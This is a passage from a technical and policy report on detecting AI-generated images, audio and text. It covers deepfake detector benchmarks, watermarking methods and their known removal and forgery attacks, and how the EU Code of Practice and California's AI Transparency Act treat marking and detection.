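A flattering choice of metric can hide poor performance. One of the image detectors caught 99.9% of the fakes and had a respectable F1 score (a common summary of detection performance) of 0.77, but it did this by labelling nearly everything fake. Its AUC was 0.56, so it ranked fakes above real pictures only slightly more often than guessing would.

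Chandra and colleagues improved the open detectors by training them further on 60% of the collection. When tested on the rest, the best audio model's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.92. They also tested 22 commercial models in the versions available in December 2024, and none reached 90% accuracy. The best commercial image model was right 82% of the time. Of the images it flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The retrained open models came close to the commercial ones on audio and video, so the companies' advantage may lie mainly in their training data.

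Background music, which forgers often add, cut the accuracy of the retrained audio models by about 18 percentage points. Even after retraining, video models were less accurate when only some of the faces were fake or when something other than a face had been changed, because most video detectors are designed to look at faces and to treat a fake video as fake throughout.

This test was hard by design, because people submitted media they could not judge themselves. The collection therefore probably contains more difficult cases than an ordinary stream of uploads. It is also narrower than it looks, since Chandra and colleagues removed pictures and videos without realistic faces, a rule that would exclude a picture of a crushed car door. The audio results should be read with particular caution, because the labellers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide what was fake, which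 favours detectors of that kind.

Chandra and colleagues also estimate that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They inferred this from how often their labellers agreed and did not test it. The labellers, unlike the detectors, could look up the original source.

### What newer detectors can do

Miyachi and Uys tested the April 2026 version of a detector that their own company, BitMind, sells. BitMind runs an open competition that rewards some participants for producing convincing fakes and others for catching them. It builds its product from the winning detectors and the new data.

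| AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, as published | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Best open model after retraining | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial model, December 2024 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| BitMind, April 2026 | 0.82 | not tested | 0.92 |

BitMind's lead over the older commercial models is small, and its developers had 16 more months to work on the same material. They also report that the detector catches only 24% of fake videos when the threshold is set so that 1% of genuine videos trigger a false alarm. On the test's 385 fake and 429 real clips, that means catching about 92 fakes and wrongly flagging four real clips. At the default threshold, it caught 224 fakes but wrongly flagged 59 real clips. A platform where genuine uploads far outnumber fakes would need something close to the stricter setting.

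Detectors are much more accurate when the generator is familiar or the test images are less selectively chosen. On a panel of 21 image generators, the BitMind detector separated real from fake almost perfectly for 18. On ordinary images collected from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, its average accuracy across real and fake images ranged from 91% to 95%, and was lowest on Facebook's heavily recompressed pictures. But on Chameleon, a set of AI images that had fooled people, the best published method that Miyachi and Uys cite is right only about 65% of the time.

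They also tested an image detector frozen in November 2025 on generators missing from its training data, and its AUC was 0.84. The April 2026 version scored 0.90 on the same images. On video fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and other recent systems, AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.94 with the newer version. The newer versions could learn from data that the older ones never had, so these gains support constant retraining but don't show that a detector can handle generators it has never seen.

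The results on partial edits are the most worrying for the insurer, because a dishonest driver can photograph a real car and have AI replace only the door. On images from four programs that fill in part of a picture, the detector caught only 41% to 53% of the fakes at its default threshold. It still gave nearly all of them higher scores than real photographs, with AUCs of at least 0.98. A lower threshold would therefore catch more, but the insurer would have to know in advance to expect this kind of fake.

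### Detectors as a complement to marking

From similar evidence, Young and colleagues at Microsoft speculate that a good proprietary detector could be right about 95% of the time on images from known generators that nobody has altered to fool it. They see detectors as a last resort for media that signing, watermarking and perceptual hashing have missed, and as the main defence when someone misuses an open-source or custom-built model, whose output may carry no mark.

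They also warn that the better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and so the more harm it does when it passes a fake as genuine. Even a correct result can be exploited. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can generate a near copy with AI, have a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic, and use that result to cast doubt on the original.

Attackers can also target the detector itself. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on manipulated pictures cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41% to 2%. But developers can only train against attacks they have thought of, so Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how many files each can submit, and returning "real" or "fake" without a confidence score, which an attacker could use to learn how the detector works.

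### The forensic clause in the EU Code

The first version of the EU Code went further than Microsoft's advice. In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that companies supplying generative models for use in other firms' systems "will implement" detectors that do not depend on a mark. They treated these detectors as an additional safeguard and an alternative to storing perceptual hashes or logs of a model's output. They also encouraged signatories to help build one combined detector for all generative models on the EU market.

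By March, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) had replaced the duty to implement such detectors with a provision that signatories "may implement" them. It still encouraged work on detectors for the whole market. Anyone who built one would have to meet the Code's full quality criteria, which gave companies a reason not to volunteer.

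The final text of June 2026 relaxed that condition to "best efforts" to match the state of the art. Bontcheva and colleagues also narrowed the clause to a company's own output after someone has stripped the marks, and allowed signatories to show the results only to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and police. They removed the clause's call for a market-wide forensic detector but kept, elsewhere in the Code, a more general encouragement to develop detection that works across AI providers.

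The drafters may have made these changes because they listened to researchers in the field. The final text says that forensic detectors "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the requirements of Article 50(2), and the law firm Slaughter and May gives the same explanation. Published test results support this explanation. The drafters also had the expertise to judge, since one vice-chair, Christian Riess, had co-written the paper that introduced FaceForensics++.

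But the order of events doesn't fit this reading well. Chandra and colleagues had published their results nine months before the first draft, so evidence of the weakness was already available when the drafters proposed the duty. When they dropped it in March, they wrote in the introduction to the second draft that elements going beyond the AI Act's obligations had become voluntary, and did not mention maturity. They did not name the forensic clause either, but it fits the description, because a company can mark its output and make the marks detectable without building a forensic detector. The argument about maturity appeared only in June. The drafters may have dropped the duty because it went beyond the Act's obligations, with the technical reason added later.

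On the other reading, the drafters gave up the only technique that works when there is no mark. The change does matter for files that have lost their marks. The first draft required a signatory whose metadata and watermark proved inadequate to keep perceptual hashes or logs where necessary, or to use a forensic detector. The final Code makes both options voluntary, so if someone removes the metadata and destroys the watermark, no mandatory measure is left to identify the file.

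Losing the duty weakened the Code less for output that never had a mark. The duty would have bound only companies that signed, and people who use an unmarked open-source model to deceive others were never going to sign. The combined detector might have detected their pictures, but the first draft encouraged it without requiring it.

The field's warning also applied mainly to unfamiliar generators. The companies covered by the first draft would have had an easier task, because each could train a detector on unlimited examples from its own model. Even then, partial edits and deliberate attacks would have caused errors, and a false alarm could discredit a genuine photograph. These are good reasons not to accept a detector in place of a mark, but weaker reasons to drop it as a backup, particularly once the drafters had decided that only experts need see its results. As the Code stands, the clause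 makes it optional for a company to build a detector for its own images whose marks have been removed and to give fact-checkers access to it.

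## Invisible watermarks and the difference between robustness and security

A company that watermarks its own output chooses the only signal its detector looks for, so it doesn't need to guess what traces its generator leaves. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, reports that detectors that work without a watermark typically have error rates above one in 1,000, and that nobody can guarantee even those rates. An engineer can calculate a watermark's false positive rate from its design, but it is much harder to predict whether the watermark will survive an attempt to remove it.

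### How a mark gets into a picture

Some of the earliest digital watermarks replaced the last binary digit of chosen pixel values. A change from 200 to 201 is invisible, but JPEG compression discards invisible detail and so destroys the mark. The solution came from military radio, where engineers spread a weak signal over many frequencies so that an enemy who jams a few of them achieves little. Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon applied this idea to media in *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (1997). They put the mark in the 1,000 largest frequency coefficients of an image, which compression has to preserve for the picture to look right.

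Barni and colleagues write the basic form of the method as

y = x + bw

where x is a list of numbers taken from the original picture, w is an equally long list of small numbers generated from a secret key, and b is one bit of the message, either +1 or −1. Suppose four coefficients of a picture are 12, −7, 3 and −5, and the key produces +1, −1, −1 and +1. With b = 1, the marked coefficients are 13, −8, 2 and −4.

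To find the mark, the detector regenerates w from the key, multiplies each coefficient by the corresponding value in w, and averages the results. The marked picture gives (13 + 8 − 2 − 4) ÷ 4 = 3.75, and the unmarked one would have given (12 + 7 − 3 − 5) ÷ 4 = 2.75, so the mark raises the average by 1. But a detector that has only the marked copy can't separate that 1 from the 2.75 that came from the picture itself.

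With more coefficients, the picture's own contribution tends to cancel out. If a mark changes each of 40,000 coefficients by 1, and the coefficients have a standard deviation of 20, the average correlation is 1 for marked pictures and 0 for unmarked ones, with a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √40,000 = 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both averages, so the false positive and false negative rates are each about 3 in 10 million.

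If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, 10,000 coefficients remain. The standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and both error rates rise to about 0.6%. The detector is still usable if the crop's position in the original picture is known.

A longer message makes the mark weaker. If the 40,000 coefficients carry 64 bits, each bit gets 625 of them, and the detector will misread about one bit in ten. Designers correct such errors with extra check bits, which also take up coefficients. A watermark therefore usually carries a short code rather than a full description. California's AI Transparency Act requires the hidden mark to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, but allows it to do so through a link.

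In spread-spectrum marking, the picture acts as noise that hides the mark. Quantisation methods avoid this by having the encoder take the picture into account. With a step of 10, for example, the encoder records a 0 by moving a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, and a 1 by moving it to the nearest number ending in 5. A coefficient of 43 becomes 40 or 45. The detector checks which kind of number is closer, so it tolerates any change smaller than 2.5, whatever the picture shows. But in this simple version, brightening the picture by 10% turns 40 into 44, which the detector wrongly reads as a 1.

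### Noise and opponents

Cox and his co-authors found that their mark survived heavy compression, cropping, and a round of printing, photocopying and scanning. None of these operations is designed to remove the mark, and an attack that is can do far more damage. In the example with 40,000 coefficients, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically moves the average correlation by only 0.0025. Someone who knew w could subtract half of it from the picture, a disturbance of the same size, and the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.5, a change 200 times as large.

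A compression test measures robustness, because compression is a disturbance like the random noise. Security depends on how hard it is for an opponent to learn w or find another change that has the same effect.

Researchers learned this difference partly from StirMark, a program Markus Kuhn wrote at the University of Cambridge in 1997. He presented the results with Fabien Petitcolas and Ross Anderson the following year. StirMark imitates a careless print and scan by stretching, shearing, rotating and bending a picture by amounts too small to notice. These changes move the coefficients out of line with w. The detector then multiplies each coefficient by the wrong element of w and gets an average near zero, although nearly all of the mark is still in the picture. StirMark defeated most of the marking products the three tested, including some that withstood compression well.

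Researchers responded with methods for realigning a distorted picture before looking for the mark, and StirMark became a standard test. The EU Code incorporates this research. Bontcheva and colleagues define "desynchronisation mechanisms" as a separate category of operations that change the position of pixels or sound samples, and require marks to withstand examples such as rotation, cropping and time stretching.

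StirMark applied the same distortions to every scheme. The Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest, which Alessandro Piva and Mauro Barni organised from December 2005, invited people to study one scheme and adapt their attacks to it. Entrants received three marked greyscale pictures and could check their altered versions against an online detector. The prize went to whoever removed all three marks with the least damage. A team led by Scott Craver at Binghamton University won without being told how the scheme worked. After the organisers published the algorithm, other entrants removed the marks with less damage.

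Patrick Bas and Teddy Furon ran a second contest, BOWS-2, in 2007 and 2008, with a new scheme designed to resist such attacks, but entrants broke that too. For the last stage the organisers supplied 10,000 pictures marked with the same key. Bas and Andreas Westfeld later showed that such a collection could reveal the key's secret structure, even if each picture was well protected on its own. Barni and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if watermarking researchers had learned one thing by the end of that decade, it was that "security is not robustness".

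### Whether a lasting mark is possible in principle

In a short 2002 article called *Why Watermarking Is Nonsense*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that these defeats reflected a deeper problem than faults in particular designs. He pointed out that researchers show a mark survives a range of changes that keep the picture close to the marked version, but an attacker is free to make larger changes. A pirate succeeds with any copy that a buyer would accept, and there are far more such copies than a test can cover.

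Pierre Moulin of the University of Illinois replied in the same magazine in 2003. He treated watermarking as a game in which the person hiding the mark and the attacker may each distort the picture by a limited amount. Under those limits, information theory shows that a message can get through with as few errors as desired if it is short enough for the size of the file. This holds even if the attacker knows the method, as long as the key stays secret.

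Moulin's mathematics is correct, but it does not fully answer Herley's argument. The two disagree about whether a fixed limit on distortion describes what an attacker may do. Rotating a photograph by one degree changes a large share of its pixel values, so it is a large distortion by a simple numerical measure, yet few viewers would mind.

Two decades later, Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and four co-authors gave Herley's worry a precise form for AI output. Young and colleagues cite their paper, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), in the Microsoft study. It defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without clearly lowering the quality of the output, and proves that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

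- The attacker can judge whether a candidate output is still a good response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to practically any other.

Under these assumptions, the attacker can move from one acceptable response to another until the result is close to a random choice among all acceptable responses. A response chosen this way rarely contains the watermark, because a detector that flagged a large share of acceptable responses would have a high false positive rate. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

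The assumptions are more plausible for some kinds of content than others. A request for a photograph of a crushed car door has very many good responses, and small changes lead from one to another. A question with a single short answer may have so few good responses that small changes cannot connect them. Zhang and his co-authors expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI systems improve, because better models also judge quality better. The theorem does not establish how much time or skill it takes to remove a mark in practice, so some marks may still deter most people.

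It also suggests one way in which AI marking is harder than copy protection. Moulin's limit on distortion applies much better to a film pirate, who needs a copy of a particular film, than to a dishonest driver, who can use any convincing picture of a damaged door.

### Marks from a willing provider

Watermarking research declined somewhat in the 2010s and revived with generative AI, according to Fernandez's doctoral thesis at Meta and the French institute Inria, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). People who now build watermarks for AI content work under different conditions from those who tried to protect music and films.

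In copy protection, a record company could mark a song, but it needed the makers of music players to agree to look for the mark. An AI provider makes the picture, marks it before anyone else has a copy, and runs the detector itself. Most of its users have no reason to remove the mark. A single unmarked copy of a film can supply every pirate, but removing the mark from one AI picture leaves all the others marked.

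The lessons of the old failures therefore apply only in part. One use of a watermark that Zhao and colleagues list is keeping AI output out of the training data for new models. Hardly anyone has a motive to sabotage that, so a mark that survives compression and cropping will mostly be enough. The insurer, however, faces a driver who has a strong motive and needs to succeed only once, so the experience of the BOWS contests applies almost in full.

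AI providers are more exposed than the record companies were to attacks that draw on many marked works. Barni and colleagues warn that a scheme needs special protection when an opponent can collect several such works. The last stage of BOWS-2 supplied 10,000 of them, and Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID system. A provider can limit the damage by changing keys. The first two drafts of the EU Code encouraged work on watermarks that a company could renew, revoke or replace, but the final text doesn't mention this.

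AI watermarks are only sometimes added during generation, though people often describe them that way. Cao (2025), in the review *Watermarking for AI Content Detection*, places SynthID's image mark inside the generator. Google's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), contradicts this: an encoder adds the mark to the finished picture, and a matching decoder reads it. The general design is the one Cox and his co-authors used, with neural networks in place of the fixed list w and the correlation. Developers of such systems usually train the two networks together on compressed, cropped and otherwise damaged copies, so the encoder learns to write marks that the decoder can still read. As with forensic detectors trained on known attacks, this training may not help against an opponent who uses a different attack.

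Fernandez and colleagues instead adjusted the last part of an image generator so that every picture it produces already contains a chosen signature. Their method, Stable Signature, has no separate marking step that someone could skip once the model leaves the provider's servers.

### Marking text

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixel values to adjust. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. The scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step, then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

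Suppose half the vocabulary is green at every step, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. The table shows the chance that someone who knew nothing about the lists would write a passage with at least as many green tokens as the marked one.

| Length of passage | Green tokens expected without a mark | Green tokens with the mark | Chance of reaching that number without a mark |
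|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | about 10% |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | about 0.3% |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | about 1 in 100 million |

A detector that wrongly flagged one student in ten would be useless, but a rate of three in 1,000 might make it useful to an expert with other evidence. This is fairly consistent with the EU Code's limit of 200 tokens. In their first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for advice on very short texts, and in their second they exempted such texts without specifying a length. According to the final text, current techniques achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, and the limit is expected to fall as methods improve. A stronger preference for green tokens would already allow a lower limit, but it can make the model choose worse words.

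Predictable text is also hard to watermark. When a model quotes a statute or gives the result of a sum, often only one next token is acceptable, so the software can't favour a green one without causing a mistake. Researchers measure the model's freedom to choose as entropy. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues required companies to measure how accuracy varied with length and entropy. The final text requires results across content of varied "length, size, diversity, and semantics", so a company could comply without separating predictable text from the rest.

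Sources appear to disagree about whether text watermarks survive paraphrasing. Cao describes green lists as highly robust to it, while Young and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable. The outcome probably depends on how much the text changes, since Cao also notes that heavy editing can disrupt the signal. A light rewording of 800 tokens may leave enough green tokens to detect the watermark, but a thorough rewrite of 200 will not. The Code sets a demanding standard by listing paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, as typical operations that a mark must withstand as far as technically feasible, rather than as attacks.

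### Recent removal results

For images, the most systematic recent evidence comes from a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. In *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the top five teams in each of the contest's two tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average, and that the images still looked good. Also in 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published a study in which they attacked a range of image watermarks and reduced the detection rate of the most resistant ones to 43%.

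These rates describe what specialists can do, so the average forger will probably do worse, at least until someone packages the methods in an easy-to-use tool. Some commercial systems may also resist removal for longer because their designs are secret. But Barni and colleagues recommend the usual rule from cryptography: assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. The results do not show that watermarks fail in ordinary use, because contest entrants deliberately try to remove them.

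In January 2026, Young and colleagues accepted that a watermark alone offers limited assurance. They advised companies to pair it with signed metadata and to use the watermark mainly to find that metadata again after someone has removed it.

### Models that anyone can download

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the model can run it with software of their choice and leave out any marking step that is not part of the weights. Most text watermarks can be left out this way because they rely on separate software to adjust which words the model produces.

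The first draft of the EU Code required signatories who released open-weight models to use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training", an approach related to Stable Signature. Before putting any generative model on the market, open or not, signatories also had to make sure that its output carried a mark.

By March 2026 the drafters had dropped the measure on open weights and merely "encouraged" model providers to add marks at the model level, wording that the final text kept. As with forensic detectors, they had a legal reason. Article 50(2) binds providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or image app, and a model on its own is only a component. The technical reason was that further training can erase the marks, as it did for image generators in research Cao cites, and many legitimate users of open models train them further anyway.

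The change leaves two gaps. First, companies that build products on other firms' models still have to mark their output, and the AI Act makes no exception here for open-source systems. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that many of these companies will be technically unable to comply without help from their suppliers. But a supplier that has not signed the Code, or that ignores its encouragement, has no duty under Article 50(2) to provide that help for a model it sells on its own. Second, people who run a downloaded model at home and supply it to nobody are not providers, so nothing obliges them to add a mark.

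The drafters also narrowed the contractual protection for marks. Both drafts required signatories to forbid users from tampering with any mark. The final text requires this only for metadata, and for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. But it does bar signatories from marketing tools designed to circumvent marks, including watermarks.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further, requiring a provider that licenses its system to others to bind them by contract to keep the system's ability to mark output. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 1 January 2027, under the 2025 amendments, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer any that don't place the required marks. This puts the duty on a small number of sites that regulators can find, though it doesn't cover copies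 that people have already downloaded.

### How durable the law requires a mark to be

California's statute also has the strictest wording on durability. It requires a hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". On its face this is a security standard, because it concerns how hard the mark is to remove deliberately. Few, if any, current image watermarks would meet it against the teams in the NeurIPS contest. But the requirement applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the law gives no test of feasibility. A provider can argue that a good current watermark is the best that is feasible, and the research on removal would support that argument.

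Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks to be "robust" as far as is technically feasible. Article 15, on high-risk AI systems, distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity much as watermarking researchers distinguish robustness from security. It treats robustness as resilience to errors and faults, and cybersecurity as resistance to people who exploit a system's weaknesses. Since Article 50(2) mentions only robustness, a company could argue that its mark has to survive compression and cropping but not deliberate attacks.

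The EU Code rules out this reading for its signatories. Its section on robustness covers "both common alterations and adversarial attacks" and deals with them separately. The Code therefore reflects the experience behind BOWS, even though it uses the word "robustness" for resistance to both.

The commitment is weaker for attacks than for ordinary processing. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks are robust to ordinary processing, but for attacks they will ensure only that robustness "is assessed", against threats they themselves select as plausible. The drafts required companies to keep updating their assessment of likely attackers and to protect their detectors with measures such as limits on the number of requests, but the final text only encourages both.

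The required measurements also became weaker. The second draft required companies to report the attack success rate, which contests such as "Erasing the Invisible" use to compare schemes. The final text replaces it with a measure of whether a signatory's detector can verify that nobody has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. This is useful against forged marks, but not when someone has erased a mark completely, because the detector then has no mark to verify.

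The drafts also listed the false negative rate, which would rise with each successful removal. The final Code's "error rate", read literally, excludes it, so a company could report an excellent figure for a watermark that any determined person can remove. The general duty to maintain performance under attack still applies, and a regulator could ask for better figures, but the Code does not require signatories to produce them in advance.

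The drafters had good reason not to copy California's wording. If Zhang et al. are right about where AI is heading, no provider will be able to guarantee a mark that nobody can remove, so a duty to assess the risk of removal is more realistic than a duty to eliminate it. But that limitation is also the best argument for keeping the attack success rate, which the insurer could have used to judge how much weight to give a detector's negative result.

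## Public detectors and forged marks

An insurer can test a claim photo for a watermark only if the company behind the image generator lets outsiders use its detector. A dishonest claimant can then use the same detector to check whether he has removed the mark. Watermark researchers described this problem in the late 1990s. By 2000 they had also shown that someone can make a mark appear in a picture that the mark's owner never touched, so a mark can be false evidence. Both problems have become more pressing since August 2026, when California began requiring large AI providers to offer free detection tools, and signatories of the EU Code took on a similar commitment.

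### What a detector gives away

In 1997, when electronics companies were considering watermark detectors for DVD players and recorders, Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz pointed out that anyone who bought such a machine could feed it altered copies of a film and see which ones it accepted. Each response would reveal a little about the secret watermark pattern, even if the pattern stayed locked inside a chip. Researchers call a detector used this way an oracle.

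A watermark detector reveals much more than a login page, which gives the same response to a password with one wrong letter as to a completely wrong one. To be robust, the detector has to accept pictures that are close to the marked one and reject those that are further away, so its answers carry information about distance.

Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed the leak in 1998. They found that, for the simple spread-spectrum detectors of the time, the number of queries needed to estimate the secret grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a pattern of 40,000 values would take some multiple of 40,000 queries. Guessing the pattern would be infeasible, since even one made only of +1s and −1s has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

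One proposed defense makes the detector's output partly random for pictures near the detection threshold, so that each answer reveals less to an attacker. Maha El Choubassi and Pierre Moulin later showed that a detector that reveals less in this way also makes more mistakes for everyone else.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) that an attacker who cannot take a device apart can still use it as an oracle, by feeding it files and seeing whether it detects a mark. His team had done this when it analysed watermarks proposed for digital music. Felten thought watermarks were most likely to work when a publisher releases each file in a single version, keeps the mark's location secret, and puts no detector in a device that the public can get. A free detector for AI images comes close to breaking the last condition, although a company that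 runs it on its own servers at least keeps the code and keys from users.

How much an attacker learns from a detector depends on the terms of access. Zhao and colleagues single out the number of files a person may test and the detail of the answer, which can range from a yes or no to a probability score. With a score, an attacker can see that a change has weakened the mark even when the verdict stays the same. They also point out that an attacker can remove or forge a mark without recovering the secret key, so keeping the key secret is not enough to protect the mark.

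Query limits slow an attacker down but don't stop the detector's answers from leaking information. At 100 queries per account per day, 40,000 queries would take one account more than a year, but a hundred accounts could make them in four days.

### The attempt to build public-key watermarks

Cryptographers had already solved a similar problem for digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that can't be used to forge one. Content Credentials work this way, so the public can verify a manifest without weakening the system. From 1999 several research groups tried to give watermarks the same property by using one key to embed the mark and a different key to detect it. Anyone could then hold the detection key without learning what pattern the owner had added.

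In the 2002 conference paper *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, Miller concluded that separate keys were not enough. He described attacks on two of the proposed systems that relied only on information in the detector. Neither attack needed the embedding key, which remained secret. A detector divides all possible pictures into those it accepts and those it rejects, and someone who knows exactly where the boundary lies can usually find a rejected picture very close to the marked one. In one of Miller's examples, the attacked picture was closer to the unmarked original than the marked copy was.

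A watermark has to survive small changes, so there will always be a boundary between content the detector accepts and content it rejects, and an attacker can look for it. Digital signatures avoid this difficulty because any change is meant to invalidate them.

Miller said attacks of this kind would fail if the nearest rejected picture were too damaged for the attacker to want, or if finding a nearby one took an unrealistic amount of computing. Using two different keys guarantees neither condition. He therefore advised researchers to design a secure detector first and then work out how to embed marks for it. He could imagine a system so well designed that even the embedding key could be public, but he knew of no existing one.

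Public-key methods have since found a narrower use in making marks hard to forge. Zhao and colleagues describe a scheme by Jaiden Fairoze and others that hides a digital signature in a language model's text. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the text came from the model, and a forger would have to reuse long unbroken stretches of genuine output to pass the test. The scheme does not make the signature hard to remove. No public watermark that is hard both to forge and to remove is in everyday use yet.

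In the second draft of the EU Code, Bontcheva and colleagues asked signatories with a suitable "asymmetric" watermark to share whatever others would need to detect it. The idea does not appear in the measures in the final text.

### Two owners of one picture

Copyright owners had hoped to use watermarks to settle disputes. A photographer would keep the unmarked original, subtract it from a disputed copy, and show that the difference contained her secret pattern. In 1998 Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung showed that a rival could produce equally good evidence for the same picture.

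The rival takes the published copy, invents a pattern of his own, and subtracts it. He then presents the result as his original. With four pixels, the numbers could look like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's original | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 |
| Photographer's pattern | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Published copy | 101 | 119 | 91 | 109 |
| Rival's pattern | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
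| Rival's supposed original | 100 | 118 | 92 | 110 |

The photographer cannot prove she was first by finding her mark in the rival's supposed original, because he can find his mark in hers the same way. Subtracting her original from his leaves 0, −2, +2 and 0. If she multiplies these differences by her pattern and takes the average, she gets (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1, which is the full strength of her mark. If he subtracts his supposed original from hers, he gets 0, +2, −2 and 0, and the average with his pattern is also 1.

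Craver and his co-authors proposed tying the mark to the picture by requiring the photographer to calculate her pattern from her original with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The rival could not meet this requirement, because he would have to calculate his pattern from his supposed original, and he can't create that original until he has a pattern to subtract.

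This remedy depends on a very low false positive rate. If one in 10,000 unrelated patterns passes the test, a rival who tries 10,000 can expect about one to pass by chance. In 2003 André Adelsbach, Stefan Katzenbeisser and Helmut Veith proposed a further safeguard, a trusted third party that signs each mark.

AI providers rarely use watermarks to claim ownership, but two companies' detectors can find marks in the same image, for example when one system generated it and another edited it. The watermarks alone may not show which was added first. The signed and time-stamped metadata that the EU Code requires can help if it is still attached.

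### A genuine mark in the wrong picture

In 2000, Martin Kutter, Sviatoslav Voloshynovskiy and Alexander Herrigel described the copy attack and showed that someone could use it to estimate the mark in one picture and transfer it to another without having the key or knowing what message the mark carried. A detector that then reports the mark in the second picture is working correctly, because the mark is real even though it is in the wrong picture.

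The basic spread-spectrum method is vulnerable to forgery because it adds the same pattern to every picture. Making the mark depend on the content helps, as it does with the ownership deadlock. For example, the encoder could compute a 32-bit perceptual hash of the picture and include it in the hidden message. The detector would read the message, compute the hash again and compare the two hashes. If someone had moved the mark to an unrelated picture, all 32 bits would match only about once in four billion tries.

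The detector can't require an exact match, however, because compression and resizing may change a few bits of the hash. If it tolerates up to four differences, an unrelated picture will pass about once in 100,000 times. A picture that differs only in one important detail is a greater risk. Replacing an intact car door with a crushed one, for example, may leave most of the hash unchanged. The hash also adds 32 bits to the message, and a longer message weakens the watermark.

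Zhao and colleagues show that robustness inherently conflicts with unforgeability. They call a watermark unforgeable if an attacker who can obtain any number of marked outputs still has only a negligible chance of producing a new one that passes. But a robust detector must accept slightly altered outputs, and a slight alteration can make an innocent picture defamatory. They propose running two tests on the same mark. A tolerant test would look for AI content, and a strict one would establish whether the model produced that exact file. A platform would use the tolerant test to label uploads, while a court would need the strict one to decide whether to blame an AI company.

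Forging a watermark is not easy with current systems. Young and colleagues say that moving a watermark from one item to another is difficult but not impossible, and they expect machine learning to help attackers. They suggest using a perceptual hash as a cross-check. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers produced convincing forgeries in text and images after studying collections of marked output.

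### Making a real photograph look synthetic

An easier way to put an AI mark on a real photograph is to have an AI company's editing tool add it. Young and colleagues describe someone who loads a genuine picture into such a tool and makes a trivial change with its "fill" or "erase" function. The tool correctly marks the result as AI-edited. If a detector then reports only that it has found an AI mark, viewers may conclude that the whole scene is invented.

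Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because the signal leads people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an honest driver publishes a photograph of her crushed door, and the other driver wants to avoid paying. He could have an AI tool erase a speck of dirt from the bumper, circulate the edited copy and invite the insurer to test it. Making watermarks harder to forge would not prevent this, because the watermark the insurer finds is a genuine one added by the AI tool.

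Young and colleagues propose giving viewers more context. A viewer who sees a thumbnail of the original and an outline of the edited area can tell that the door is as the camera recorded it. These details have to come from a signed manifest, either attached to the file or stored elsewhere and found through the watermark. After comparing 60 possible combinations of results, they recommend that public tools consider showing only the combinations backed by a manifest that matches the file exactly.

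The EU Code is less helpful on this point. It requires signatories to provide detection for every marking technique they use and, where feasible, to state which technique produced a result. But it only encourages them to record what kind of edit the AI made, and it lets them decide whether to show where. The second draft required the metadata to distinguish AI-generated content from AI-manipulated content. The final text calls for information on "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated", which a company could read as permission to use one label for both. The case of the driver with the erased speck of dirt depends entirely on that distinction.

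Conversely, an attacker could make an AI picture look authentic by removing its watermark and manifest and adding a false camera record signed with a stolen certificate. A watermark detector would not protect against this attack.

### What the law requires of detectors

The free tool that California's AI Transparency Act requires must tell users whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio file. It must accept uploads and web links, and support an API so that other software can use it automatically. Newsrooms and platforms need automatic access to check files in bulk, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to query the tool thousands of times.

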